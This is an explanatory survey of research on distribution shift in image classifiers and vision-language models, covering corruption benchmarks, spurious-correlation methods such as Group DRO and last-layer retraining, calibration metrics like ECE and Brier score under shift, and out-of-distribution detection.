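In a controlled experiment on distribution shift, the researcher changes one known thing about the inputs and leaves the rest alone. If a classifier recognizes a photograph but fails on a blurred copy, the blur caused the failure. Researchers who work with images mostly either corrupt test pictures, for example with noise or fog, or build a training set in which a chosen shortcut predicts the label and then test on pictures where it doesn't.

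### Corrupted photographs

ImageNet, a large collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 kinds of object, was the standard test of image classifiers for years. In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) created ImageNet-C by digitally corrupting its test photographs in 15 ways, each at five levels of severity. The corruptions imitate camera noise, blur, weather such as snow and fog, and digital faults such as heavy compression. The object in the photograph stays the same, so this is covariate shift as long as the object remains recognizable. Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage training on these corruptions because earlier studies had found that training on one kind of blur didn't carry over to other kinds.

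Some corruptions are harder than others, so Hendrycks and Dietterich compare each network with AlexNet, an influential network from 2012. For each corruption:

corruption error = (sum of the network's error rates at severities 1 to 5) / (sum of AlexNet's error rates at severities 1 to 5)

Suppose a network's error rates in fog are 30, 40, 50, 60 and 70%, and AlexNet's are 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90%. The network's corruption error for fog is the sum of its rates divided by the sum of AlexNet's, which is 250/350, or 71%. The mean corruption error is the average over all 15 corruptions. AlexNet scores 100 by definition, and lower scores are better.

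ResNet-50, a standard network in 2019, scored 76.7. On clean photographs its error rate was 23.9% against AlexNet's 43.5%, a ratio of 55%, so the corruptions erased much of its lead. A relative version of the score subtracts each network's error on clean photographs to count only the errors that the corruptions add. ResNet-50 scored 105 on this version, slightly worse than AlexNet. Years of progress had made networks more accurate, but they still lost as much accuracy under corruption. One exception was ResNeXt-101, a larger network with a different design, which scored 62.2, and 80.1 on the relative version.

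Scores have improved a great deal since then. *DINOv3* (2025) reports 19.6 for the DINOv3 network, which Meta trained on unlabeled images, and 24.1 for its predecessor. These are probably mean corruption errors too, which would make DINOv3's score about a quarter of ResNet-50's. Accuracy on clean photographs doesn't fully explain the differences between recent networks. SigLIP 2, which learned from images paired with text, is slightly more accurate than DINOv3 on clean photographs (89.1% against 88.4%) but has a worse score on corrupted ones (30.0). However, networks trained on huge image collections have probably seen many blurred and foggy photographs, so ImageNet-C may no longer test them on unfamiliar corruptions.

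The averages also combine very different levels of difficulty. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025), a ResNet-50 and a range of newer networks did worse with every step in severity. *SwordBench* (2026) leaves out the highest severity because the damage often hides the object. A wrong answer at that level may reflect missing information in the picture rather than a weakness in the network.

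Researchers now run similar tests on vision-language models, which answer written questions about images. *VLM-RobustBench* (2026) tests 11 of these models on 133 alterations: 42 corruptions at three strengths each, and seven changes that are either on or off. A model's number of parameters did not by itself determine its robustness.

### Texture and shape

Robert Geirhos and colleagues proposed one explanation for this fragility in 2019. They reported that networks trained on ImageNet rely more on texture than on shape. Such a network tends to label a cat's outline filled with elephant skin as an elephant. Noise and blur damage fine texture more than overall shape, so they should lower accuracy more in a network that relies on texture.

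To fix this, they repainted the training photographs in the style of paintings, which keeps the shapes but replaces the textures. Hendrycks and Dietterich found that training a ResNet-50 on both ordinary and repainted photographs lowered its error score on ImageNet-C from 76.7 to 69.3. This supports the explanation, although ResNeXt-101 improved more without any repainted photographs.

The evidence on current networks is less direct. A sketch keeps an object's outline but loses most of its natural texture. A classifier built on DINOv3 and trained on ordinary photographs identified 71.3% of sketches of ImageNet objects, compared with 88.4% of photographs. The network can therefore recognize most objects without their usual texture and colour, but its accuracy is 17 points lower. Because a sketch has no misleading texture, this result doesn't show which cue the network would rely on if texture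 and shape conflicted.

### Birds on the wrong background

The standard planted shortcut is the background in Waterbirds, a dataset that Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They combined photographs of birds with pictures of land or water. The 4,795 training images fall into four groups: 3,498 landbirds on land, 1,057 waterbirds on water, 184 landbirds on water and 56 waterbirds on land. The background matches the bird in 95% of these images. The bird always determines the label, unlike the digit's shape in Colored MNIST, so a network could label every image correctly without using the background.

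Sagawa and colleagues trained an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50 on Waterbirds in the standard way. Its accuracy on new images was 97.3% on average but 60.0% on the worst group. The average can be high despite this failure because it weights each group by its share of the training data. Waterbirds on land are 1.2% of the training images, so a network that got all of them wrong would lose only 1.2 points of average accuracy.

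### Training for the worst group

Group distributionally robust optimization (Group DRO) minimizes the loss of the group where the network does worst:

minimize, over all settings of the network, the largest of the groups' average losses

This protects against any change in the mix of groups, because the loss on a mixture can't exceed the loss on its worst group. Training requires a group label for every example, but the finished network doesn't. The algorithm of Sagawa and colleagues gives each group a weight and repeats these steps:

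1. Draw a training example and compute its loss.
2. Multiply its group's weight by a factor that grows exponentially with the loss.
3. Rescale the weights so that they add up to 1.
4. Adjust the network to reduce the example's loss, with a step proportional to the group's weight.

For example, suppose four groups each have a weight of 0.25, the loss on one group is 2, and the step size for the weights is 0.1. That group's weight is multiplied by e^0.2, or about 1.22, and becomes 0.29 after the four weights are rescaled to sum to 1. Groups with high losses thus gain influence over the network.

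Group DRO was not enough by itself, because a large network can memorize every training image, including the 56 waterbirds on land. The training loss is then close to zero in every group, which leaves Group DRO almost nothing to correct. In CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits, few of the blond people are men. When the task was to recognize blond hair, worst-group accuracy was 41.1% with either method.

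Group DRO worked much better when Sagawa and colleagues prevented the network from fitting every training example, either by penalizing large weights or by stopping training early. The network then has to lose accuracy on some examples. With a strong penalty on Waterbirds, ordinary training lost accuracy on the rare groups, and its worst-group accuracy was 21.3%, against 84.6% for Group DRO. They then raised Group DRO's worst-group accuracy to 90.5% by adding to each group's loss a term proportional to 1/√n, where n is the group's size. This term is about eight times as large for waterbirds on land as for landbirds on land.

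They also compared Group DRO with a simpler method that draws examples from every group equally often. After tuning all three methods, they measured these worst-group accuracies:

| Task | Ordinary training | Equal sampling | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.7% | 88.0% | 91.4% |
| CelebA | 47.8% | 83.3% | 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | 66.4% | 64.8% | 77.7% |

Equal sampling gave most of the benefit on the two image tasks but failed on MultiNLI, where the model must decide whether one sentence contradicts another and can use words like "never" as a shortcut. Group DRO also modestly lowered average accuracy on Waterbirds, from 97.0% to 93.5%.

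Group DRO depends on knowing the right groups. In *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance*, Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues (2026) point out that it has no direct control over a group nobody has labelled. They proved that any set of groups contains at least one that causes a problem if left out: either ordinary training already solves the remaining Group DRO problem as well as possible, or some optimal Group DRO solution does worse on the omitted group than ordinary training does.

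### Retraining only the last layer

A network that classifies by background may still have learned to recognize birds. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko and two co-authors (2022) argued that networks trained in the ordinary way often learn the stable features well enough but give them too little weight in the final layer. Their method, deep feature reweighting, trains the whole network as usual, then freezes everything except the last layer and retrains that layer on a small set where the shortcut doesn't hold, such as equal numbers of images from the four groups. This retraining is a logistic regression on the features that the network has already computed (*Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, 2023).

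Kirichenko's group reported matching the best existing methods on standard tests. With large ImageNet networks, retraining the last layer took minutes on one graphics processor and reduced reliance on both background and texture. Texture bias may therefore come partly from how a network weights its features rather than from which features it has learned.

The method is less reliable when examples are scarce. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations*, tested it on microscope images of ovarian follicles, where size is a shortcut for maturity. With 93 images per group for the second stage, the method raised worst-group accuracy from 48.1% to 70.8%, while Group DRO reached 66.7%. On an artificial task with eight images per group, it raised worst-group accuracy only from 1.8% to 4.8%, while Group DRO reached 50.3%. The network already classified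 those few images perfectly, so retraining had almost no errors to learn from. Delzer and Bender reused training images to give every method the same data, but the method works better with images that weren't used in training, so their comparison probably understates how well it can perform.

Retraining the last layer also can't restore information that earlier layers have discarded. In *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024) found that networks sometimes discard important attributes before the last layer. They retrained a classifier on selected features from all layers, which significantly improved worst-group accuracy on several standard tests.

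### Finding the exceptions without group labels

Group labels are expensive, and Gourabathina and colleagues note that some methods that train without them still use them to choose settings. Kumar (2026), in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, proposed a method that doesn't use group labels at any stage. Kumar trained a network on Waterbirds in the ordinary way, blurred every training image, and split each class by whether blurring changed the predicted class. Kumar then trained a new network, drawing equally from the four resulting sets.

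| Group | Predictions changed by blur | Accuracy, ordinary training | Accuracy, rebalanced without labels | Accuracy, rebalanced with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 7.3% | 99.7% | 97.8% | 96.8% |
| Landbirds on water | 70.7% | 77.8% | 81.0% | 89.7% |
| Waterbirds on land | 69.6% | 57.3% | 80.8% | 85.8% |
| Waterbirds on water | 3.5% | 93.6% | 93.5% | 91.9% |

Worst-group accuracy rose from 57.3% to 80.8%, about four-fifths of the gain from using true group labels. Only 169 of the 462 images with changed predictions were real exceptions to the background rule. The other 293 did little harm, because the network merely saw them more often than necessary. But accuracy for landbirds on water rose by only 3 points, compared with 12 when Kumar used the true labels.

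Kumar's explanation is that the network classifies typical images by a shared rule and memorizes the exceptions one by one, which makes its predictions on the exceptions fragile. Another possibility is that blur removes the bird's details but leaves the background colour, so the network falls back on the shortcut. If so, the method might miss a shortcut that is itself a fine detail, such as a small mark on an X-ray. The evidence so far comes from one dataset, one training run and one strength of blur.

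### Choosing a model with two validation images

Researchers usually choose each method's settings by accuracy on a validation set, a sample kept out of training. If this sample contains the same shortcut as the training data, a model's average accuracy on it is misleading. In one of Delzer and Bender's tests, a network had to find cancer in tissue images that differed in colour between two hospitals. It was right on 99.0% of the validation images but on only 9.2% of the test images in the group where it did worst.

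The average of the groups' accuracies can be used instead, but only if the validation set has enough images from each group. In most of Delzer and Bender's datasets, the validation set had 200 images, with only two from each minority group. Accuracy on such a group can only be 0, 50 or 100%, and one image changes the average over four groups by 12.5 points. A model that is right on half of a group's images has a one in four chance of getting both validation images right, so about five out of 20 such models would score 100% on that group by luck.

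This affected the choice of settings. One method Delzer and Bender tested removes the shortcut from the network's internal representation at a chosen layer. In a version of the blond-hair task, validation accuracy was highest when they removed it after the first layer, but test accuracy was highest when they removed it after the sixth. The problem also occurred with the follicle images, which had larger minority groups. The chosen version averaged 76.6% accuracy across the test groups, while a version that differed in one setting would have averaged 81.1%. A method may therefore be able to correct a shortcut even though its users can't tell which version does so.

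### Shortcuts in vision-language models

Nobody can plant a shortcut in the training data of a finished commercial model, so Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, used a model's errors to find shortcuts it had already learned. From 55,911 questions about images, they collected 11,225 that OpenAI's GPT-4o had answered wrongly. GPT-4o and then human reviewers selected the errors that a shortcut seemed to explain, such as answering "rainy" for a sunny scene that contains an umbrella. For each error, the researchers generated ten images with the misleading feature and ten without it. They kept the question if at least one of three models scored at least 30 points lower with the feature present. The resulting dataset, SpuriVerse, contains 124 shortcuts.

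All 15 models tested did worse than random guessing on the original questions. The best score was 37.9%, against 40.7% for guessing, while the same models scored between 64% and 85% on ordinary questions. The scores are low partly because of how the questions were selected, especially for GPT-4o, which scored 15.3% on questions chosen because it had failed them. But Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet wasn't used to select the questions and still scored only 27.4%, so models from different companies seem to share many shortcuts. Some of these shortcuts involve texture or material, as when a model mistakes a scarf for a stuffed toy. The scores don't show how often shortcuts mislead a model in ordinary use, and the newest models tested date from spring 2025.

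Warning GPT-4o about misleading features raised its score from 16.1% to 41.9%, which is still close to guessing. Further training had a larger effect. After Yang and colleagues trained a version of Meta's Llama 3.2 on the generated images with misleading features, its accuracy on shortcuts it had not seen in training rose from 41.6% to 80.0%, but its accuracy on ordinary questions fell from 73.4% to 56.8%. They think this drop suggests that models rely on shortcuts for part of their normal performance. The model may instead have learned to reject the most obvious answer, which was wrong in every training example but is usually right elsewhere.

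### Planted shifts and real ones

Yang and colleagues call benchmarks like Waterbirds contrived. In Waterbirds, the designers chose the shortcut, set its strength at 95% and included all four groups in the training data. A new hospital may differ in ways nobody has listed and have kinds of patients missing from the training data. ImageNet-C applies one main corruption at a time, but a night photo from a new camera site may be noisy, blurred and full of unfamiliar scenery at once.

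Delzer and Bender found unplanned shortcuts in their own data when they tried to recover the planted groups by sorting images according to which parts the network had used. In the tissue images, the sorting picked out a black bar that appeared only in pictures of healthy tissue, instead of the colour difference between the hospitals. In the celebrity portraits, it often followed background colour instead of gender. A method that removed only the planted shortcut would have left these in place. Good results on Waterbirds show that a method can correct a shortcut its designers already know about. Testing whether it also helps at new hospitals or camera sites requires data from those sites.

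## Controlled experiments on confidence: calibration as the data shift

Researchers can also use the corrupted photographs that lower a classifier's accuracy to test whether its confidence falls by the same amount. If it does, users can see that they need to check more of its answers.

### Measuring the gap

Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts predictions into bins of similar confidence, finds the gap between confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps:

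ECE = Σₘ (nₘ/N) × |accuracy in bin m − average confidence in bin m|

Here nₘ is the number of predictions in bin m and N is the total. Researchers often use 15 bins. An ECE of 0.10 means confidence and accuracy differ by ten percentage points on average.

Suppose a model labels 100 photographs as cat or dog, first with the scenes in clear weather and then in fog, and its confidence in each answer stays the same.

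| Confidence | Predictions | Correct, clear | Correct, fog |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60 | 57 | 42 |
| 75% | 20 | 15 | 10 |
| 55% | 20 | 10 | 10 |

Accuracy falls from 82% in clear weather to 62% in fog, while average confidence stays at 83%. In clear weather, only the lowest bin has a gap between confidence and accuracy. The gap is 5 points, so the ECE is 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01. In fog, the gaps are 25, 25 and 5 points, so the ECE is 0.6 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.21. In real tests, confidence usually falls too, but by less than accuracy does.

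The Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950, is the average squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the truth:

Brier score = (1/N) Σᵢ Σₖ (pᵢₖ − yᵢₖ)²

In this formula, pᵢₖ is the probability that the model gives to label k for example i, and yᵢₖ is 1 for the correct label and 0 for the others. The score runs from 0, which is perfect, to 2. With two labels, a correct answer at 95% confidence adds 0.05² + 0.05² = 0.005, and a wrong one adds 0.95² + 0.95² = 1.805. The cat and dog model scores 0.23 in clear weather and 0.55 in fog. Its score in fog is worse than the 0.50 it would get by giving each label 50% every time.

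### How a network produces a confidence

A network's last layer computes a score zₖ for each label, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

A score of 3 for "cat" and 0 for "dog" gives "cat" a probability of 95%. The highest probability is the network's confidence.

A model's confidence may not match its accuracy, even on familiar data. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) compared two networks on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. LeNet, a five-layer design from the 1990s, was well calibrated, but a 110-layer ResNet was far too confident. They traced the problem to the training loss, the negative log-likelihood (NLL). For each example, this is minus the logarithm of the probability the network gives to the correct label. Raising that probability from 90% to 99% cuts the loss from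 0.11 to 0.01, so a large network that already classifies nearly every training example correctly can keep lowering its loss by becoming more confident. Later in the ResNet's training, its error on test pictures fell from 29% to 27% while its NLL on them got worse.

Their remedy, temperature scaling, divides every score by one number T, the temperature, before applying softmax. A temperature of 2 turns scores of 3 and 0 into 1.5 and 0, which lowers the confidence from 95% to 82%. The scaling never changes the predicted label. The chosen T is the one that minimizes the negative log-likelihood (NLL) on validation examples.

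Other methods average the predictions of several networks. Dropout switches off a random fraction of a network's units at each training step. It is normally turned off after training, but Monte Carlo dropout keeps it on, runs the same input through the network many times and averages the results. Variational inference learns a probability distribution over plausible values for each weight, and averages predictions over weights drawn from it. Both methods have versions that need less computation because they randomize only the last layer.

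Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) proposed a simpler method, the deep ensemble, in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*. It trains several networks separately and combines their predictions. The networks can have the same design and training data, and differ only in their random starting weights and the random order of the examples. An ensemble of ten takes ten times as much computation to train and run as a single network, and ten times as much storage.

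### Why disagreement can reveal a shift

Temperature scaling converts scores to confidence in the same way before and after a shift. Suppose that on validation photographs, answers are right 82% of the time when the two classes have scores of 3 and 0, so that a temperature of 2 gives the correct confidence. In fog, answers with the same scores may be right only 60% of the time, but the confidence will still be 82%. Correcting it would require information about fog, which the validation photographs don't contain. Guo and colleagues explicitly assumed that the training, validation and test data all come from the same distribution.

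Disagreement between separately trained networks provides information that one network's scores lack. Training pushes the networks towards the same answers on familiar photographs but does little to determine their answers on unfamiliar ones. If five networks each give a clear photograph of a cat a 95% chance of being a cat, their average is 95%. If three of them give a foggy photograph of a cat 95% and the other two give it 5%, the average falls to 59%, without anyone having to label a foggy photograph.

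Ensembling works only if the networks make different mistakes. If five networks have learned to recognize waterbirds by the water, they will all classify a landbird on a lake as a waterbird, and the ensemble will be confidently wrong. Methods that randomize only the last layer have a similar weakness, because their samples share the same features and differ only in how they weight them.

### The 2019 comparison

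Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, tested these methods on images, text and advertising records. They tuned each method on familiar data, except on ImageNet. They then increased the shift step by step.

For images, Ovadia and colleagues used MNIST digits, which they rotated or moved sideways, along with ImageNet and CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They distorted the photographs with 16 types of corruption from Hendrycks and Dietterich, each at five intensities, which made 80 distorted test sets for each collection. The advertising data came from Criteo and contained 37 million records, each with 13 numerical and 26 categorical features, from which a network predicts whether someone will click on an ad. To imitate categories that appear and disappear over time, they replaced categorical values with random ones at a gradually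 increasing rate.

The table gives the ECE across the shifted versions of each dataset. A quarter of the versions had an ECE above the upper quartile.

| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile | Criteo, median | Criteo, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax alone | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.102 | 0.164 | 0.097 | 0.135 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.072 | 0.129 | 0.113 | 0.149 |
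| Dropout | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.043 | 0.109 | 0.085 | 0.116 |
| Dropout, last layer | 0.136 | 0.292 | 0.071 | 0.123 | 0.100 | 0.136 |
| Variational inference | 0.064 | 0.187 | not run | not run | 0.254 | 0.254 |
| Variational inference, last layer | 0.135 | 0.275 | 0.106 | 0.148 | 0.127 | 0.162 |
| Ensemble | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.032 | 0.053 | 0.100 | 0.141 |

Calibration worsened with every method tested as the shift grew, and good calibration on familiar data did not usually carry over to shifted data. Temperature scaling, for example, worked well on familiar data and under mild shifts. Its lower-quartile ECE on the distorted CIFAR-10 sets was 0.022, better than the ensemble's 0.031. But its upper-quartile ECE was 0.180, well above the ensemble's 0.110. Even the ensemble's confidence was therefore off by an average of at least 11 percentage points on a quarter of those sets.

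On Criteo, temperature scaling did worse than no correction in both ECE and Brier score. Brier scores were generally poor. About a quarter of the records are clicks, so a model that gave every ad a 25% chance of being clicked would score about 0.38. The median score across shifts was 0.366 for the ensemble and 0.373 for dropout, but softmax alone (0.385) and softmax with temperature scaling (0.391) did slightly worse than that constant prediction.

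Ensembles did best on most measures and datasets. Ovadia and colleagues used ten networks in their main tests, but five gave most of the benefit, and going up to 50 added little. The benefit seems to come from having separate networks and not merely from greater size, since networks with twice as many filters were no better calibrated than the originals under medium and strong shifts. On Criteo, however, dropout had a lower ECE than the ensemble and overtook it in Brier score once more than 60% of the categorical values were random.

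Variational inference had the lowest accuracy on ordinary MNIST digits but the best Brier score once the digits were strongly rotated or moved. It was hard to extend to larger problems. For CIFAR-10, Ovadia and colleagues had to modify the network and carefully tune its starting values, and they had no full version for ImageNet. On Criteo, variational inference had a Brier score of 0.512 at every quartile, about what a model would get by predicting "no click" with near certainty for every ad. The ranking of methods on MNIST poorly predicted their ranking on other datasets.

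For text, they trained a network on ten of the 20 topics in a collection of newsgroup posts, then gave it posts from the other ten. None of the labels the network knew was correct for these posts, so they tested whether it became less certain. Only the ensemble did so consistently, and temperature scaling made little difference. Such inputs raise the separate problem of when a model should refuse to answer.

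### What a low ECE can hide

ECE has known faults. It averages confidences within a bin, so errors in opposite directions can cancel. In an example from *Calibration through the Lens of Interpretability* (2024), half the predictions in a bin are 0.35 and half are 0.65, but the correct value for all of them is 0.5. The ECE is zero, although every prediction is off by 0.15. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) adds that the standard version covers only the highest-probability label, that nearly empty bins make it erratic, and that it tends to fall as the number of test examples grows, even for the same model.

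A model can also have a low ECE with useless confidences. Chidambaram and Ge (2024) showed this in *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models*, using a vision transformer on ImageNet. They measured the model's accuracy on 10,000 images, then used that number as its confidence in every prediction for 40,000 others.

| Version | Accuracy | ECE | NLL | Brier score |
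|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 85.1% | 0.094 | 0.65 | 0.227 |
| With temperature scaling | 85.1% | 0.026 | 0.57 | 0.220 |
| With the same confidence for every answer | 85.1% | 0.002 | 1.45 | 0.275 |

The constant confidence had by far the best ECE, but it doesn't help a doctor decide which diagnoses to check. Chidambaram and Ge found that many influential papers rely only on accuracy and ECE, and anyone who did the same here would rank the constant confidence first.

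The NLL and the Brier score expose the trick because they are strictly proper scoring rules, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score only by giving the true probabilities. If an event has true probability p and the forecast is q, the expected Brier score, summed over the two outcomes, is 2(p − q)² + 2p(1 − p). The second term does not depend on the forecast, and the first is zero only when q equals p.

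Over a whole dataset, the Brier score splits into three parts:

Brier score = uncertainty − resolution + reliability

Uncertainty depends only on how common each label is. Resolution measures how well the predictions separate cases with different outcomes. Reliability measures miscalibration, so a lower value is better. A weather forecaster who always announces the yearly average chance of rain has perfect reliability and no resolution.

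Ensembles still have the best Brier scores in the 2019 results, with a median of 0.299 on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.425 for softmax alone, and 0.667 on ImageNet, compared with 0.733. On ImageNet, dropout cut the median ECE from 0.102 to 0.043, but its Brier score of 0.754 was worse than that of softmax alone. Temperature scaling's improvement on ImageNet nearly disappears when measured by Brier score, which was 0.726.

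Proper scores have drawbacks too. They combine accuracy with calibration, so a worse score under shift doesn't by itself show that calibration got worse. Ovadia and colleagues separated these components on Criteo and found that most of the decline came from reliability, the calibration component. They also note that the NLL can overweight very small probabilities and that the Brier score is insensitive to the probabilities of rare events.

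The objection to ECE weakens claims of good calibration more than findings of poor calibration. As *JUCAL* (2026) points out, uninformative models can minimize ECE, but a very high value still indicates bad uncertainty estimates. The large errors that Ovadia and colleagues measured under strong shifts are therefore real failures. Evidence that a method has fixed them should include a better Brier score or NLL as well as a lower ECE.

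### Newer networks and the limits of the 2019 findings

Ovadia and colleagues used image networks that are now old and small. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer et al., 2021) studied image classifiers that were then state of the art and found that the most recent were among the best calibrated, especially those that don't use convolutions, the small sliding filters in a ResNet. Under shift, calibration still worsened, but more slowly in these networks, and larger models were better calibrated than smaller ones. Neither size nor the amount of pretraining fully explained the differences, so Minderer and colleagues suggested that the design of the network matters a great deal.

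Some newer networks become better calibrated as the data shift, an exception to the finding that calibration always worsens. Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, tested three newer networks, ConvNeXt, EVA and BEiT, and found them underconfident on ordinary ImageNet photographs. ConvNeXt was right 86.2% of the time, with an ECE of 0.094. An older vision transformer was less accurate, at 81.8%, but better calibrated, with an ECE of 0.038. As corruption grew, the ECE of the newer networks fell while that of the older ones rose. On ImageNet-V2, a set of new photographs collected by ImageNet's original procedure, the ECE fell by 0.022 to 0.037 for the newer networks and rose by 0.016 to 0.051 for the older ones.

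Two errors are cancelling here: the network is underconfident on clean images, and corruption lowers its accuracy more than its confidence. Suppose a network is right 86% of the time with an average confidence of 77%. Under corruption its accuracy falls to 60% and its confidence to 58%, so the gap shrinks from 9 points to 2, although the network has become much less useful. Temperature scaling on clean photographs would remove the initial underconfidence, but confidence under corruption might then be 67%, which is 7 points too high. Hekler and colleagues observed temperature scaling worsen calibration in this way. At the highest severity, it raised EVA's ECE by 0.034.

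The exception may not extend far beyond ordinary photographs. When Hekler and colleagues retrained several networks, including ConvNeXt and BEiT, to classify skin lesions and then corrupted the images, ECE rose along with the error rate in all of them. They conclude that the robustness on ImageNet came from pretraining on huge numbers of similar pictures rather than from the networks' design, which Minderer and colleagues emphasize. The skin test is more direct evidence because it changed the data and kept the designs, though it covers only one medical dataset.

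The finding that good calibration on familiar data doesn't carry over to shifted data has held up much better. Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested 16 networks on satellite and aerial images. Half had been pretrained on such images, and most of the others on ordinary photographs. For each of four classification tasks, they trained only a final layer on top of each fixed network. On clean images, the two groups were equally accurate and equally well calibrated. Adding synthetic clouds of medium severity reduced average accuracy from 84% to 34% and made nearly every network overconfident.

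Lehmann and colleagues compared how the networks ranked on clean and cloudy images using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for an identical order and 0 for no relation. For accuracy, τ was 0.39, so about 70% of pairs of networks kept their order. For ECE, it was 0.07, or about 54% of pairs, which is hardly better than chance. These figures are imprecise because there were only 16 networks, but the agreement also declined under blur and sensor noise. Choosing the network with the best calibration on clean images would have been nearly useless for ensuring good calibration on cloudy ones.

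On average, the networks pretrained on satellite images became more overconfident than those pretrained on ordinary photographs. The pretraining may not be the cause, because the two groups also differed in design, size and training recipe. The satellite group's internal representations changed less when clouds appeared, even though its accuracy fell just as much. This may explain the greater overconfidence, because the final layer's input would then carry little information about the problem. The evidence is only a correlation, and one network, Panopticon, was the least overconfident of all even though its representations changed about as little.

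Temperature scaling has also remained weak under shift. In the group pretrained on satellite images, the average ECE under moderate clouds was 0.400 without it and 0.403 with it. Methods that target covariate shift can do better. In *Expectation Consistency Loss* (2026), networks trained on ImageNet photographs had an ECE above 0.55 on sketches of the same objects, and the proposed method often brought it below 0.15. Such methods usually require collecting unlabeled inputs from the new conditions first.

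Calibration under shift can also be improved without data from the new conditions. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, trained 420 models for eight tasks with naturally occurring shifts, including mammograms from different scanners and animal photographs from new places. When they fitted the temperature, they added pictures of textures unrelated to the task, about one for every ten ordinary validation images. This consistently improved the calibration of single models under shift, and it worked at least as well as a more elaborate method designed for the same purpose. The textures have no correct label, so they probably push the fit towards a higher temperature, which lowers confidence on all images. This would also explain why calibration on familiar images sometimes got worse.

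Ensembles remain among the most effective methods. Roschewitz and colleagues found that even ensembles of three models were better calibrated under shift than single models, whatever other correction they applied. Ensembles of models fine-tuned from large pretrained networks gave the best results. Ensembles also help when the model predicts a number instead of a label. In *Evaluating Predictive Uncertainty and Robustness to Distributional Shift Using Real World Data*, Lakara, Seth and colleagues (2021) reduced a comparable calibration error in temperature forecasts from 3.55 to 1.08 by combining ten models.

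Ensembles helped much less in the satellite tests. For one network, Prithvi, an ensemble lowered the ECE by 0.026 under moderate cloud but raised it by 0.027 under the heaviest cloud. The five members of each ensemble shared one fixed network and differed only in their final layers, so they all used the same image features. In 2019, applying dropout only to the last layer had failed on CIFAR-10, probably for the same reason. The common practice of adding small task-specific layers to one large shared network may therefore lose much of the benefit of an ensemble.

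Methods that lower a model's confidence under shift often worsen its calibration on familiar data. Lehmann and colleagues tried a final layer based on Gaussian processes, a statistical method that builds uncertainty into its predictions. It roughly halved the ECE under heavy cloud but tripled it on clean images, from 0.036 to 0.108. Roschewitz and colleagues found a similar trade-off in ensembles. Applying temperature scaling to each member before averaging gave better calibration under shift, while applying it to the average worked better on familiar images. The choice depends on how often the model will encounter unfamiliar conditions, which cannot be estimated from a validation set collected under the original conditions.

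## Tests of abstention, prediction sets and language-model confidence under shift

Besides reporting its uncertainty, a system can act on it by declining to answer when an input looks unfamiliar, or by returning several possible labels instead of one. Both depend on a threshold chosen under the original conditions, and a shift can make it wrong.

### Refusing unfamiliar inputs

An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector scores each input and rejects those that score below a threshold. The simplest score is the network's softmax confidence. Another is the energy score, ln Σₖ exp(zₖ), where zₖ is the network's raw score for label k. Raw scores of 3 and 0 give the same 95% confidence as raw scores of 10 and 7, but the energy score is about 3 for the first pair and 10 for the second. The energy score therefore reflects the overall size of the raw scores, which softmax discards.

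Researchers usually choose the threshold that accepts 95% of familiar inputs. The false positive rate at 95% true positives, or FPR95, is the share of unfamiliar inputs that the same threshold accepts. If it accepts 950 of 1,000 familiar pictures and 600 of 1,000 unfamiliar ones, the FPR95 is 60%. Another measure, AUROC, doesn't require choosing a threshold and is the probability that a random familiar input scores higher than a random unfamiliar one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

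Ming, Yin and Li (2021), in *On the Impact of Spurious Correlation for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, tested how a shortcut affects detection. They trained networks on versions of Waterbirds in which the background matched the bird in 50%, 70% or 90% of pictures. They tested the energy score on land and water scenes without birds, and on three image collections unrelated to birds or their habitats. The table gives the FPR95.

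| Unfamiliar pictures | 50% match | 70% match | 90% match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land and water scenes | 59.9% | 74.2% | 74.4% |
| Other scenes (iSUN) | 19.7% | 43.2% | 57.4% |
| Other scenes (LSUN) | 22.6% | 43.3% | 52.7% |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 15.3% | 25.5% | 43.9% |

The rise from 60% to 74% on land and water scenes is uncertain by itself, because results varied by about 12 points over four training runs. But the rate rose by more on the other three collections. The shortcut can't be the only cause of the failures, since the detector accepted 60% of land and water scenes even when the background carried no information about the bird. Those scenes look much like the training pictures without the bird.

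Scores based on the network's internal representation did far better on some inputs. The Mahalanobis score measures how far an input's representation lies from the centre of each class. At a 70% match, its average FPR95 on the three unrelated collections was 0.8%, compared with 47.5% for softmax confidence. On land and water scenes, it only cut the rate from 74.7% to 69.4%. Another representation-based score had a rate of 58.3% on those scenes, but it did worse than the energy score on a hair-colour task.

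### Why a shortcut makes the wrong inputs look familiar

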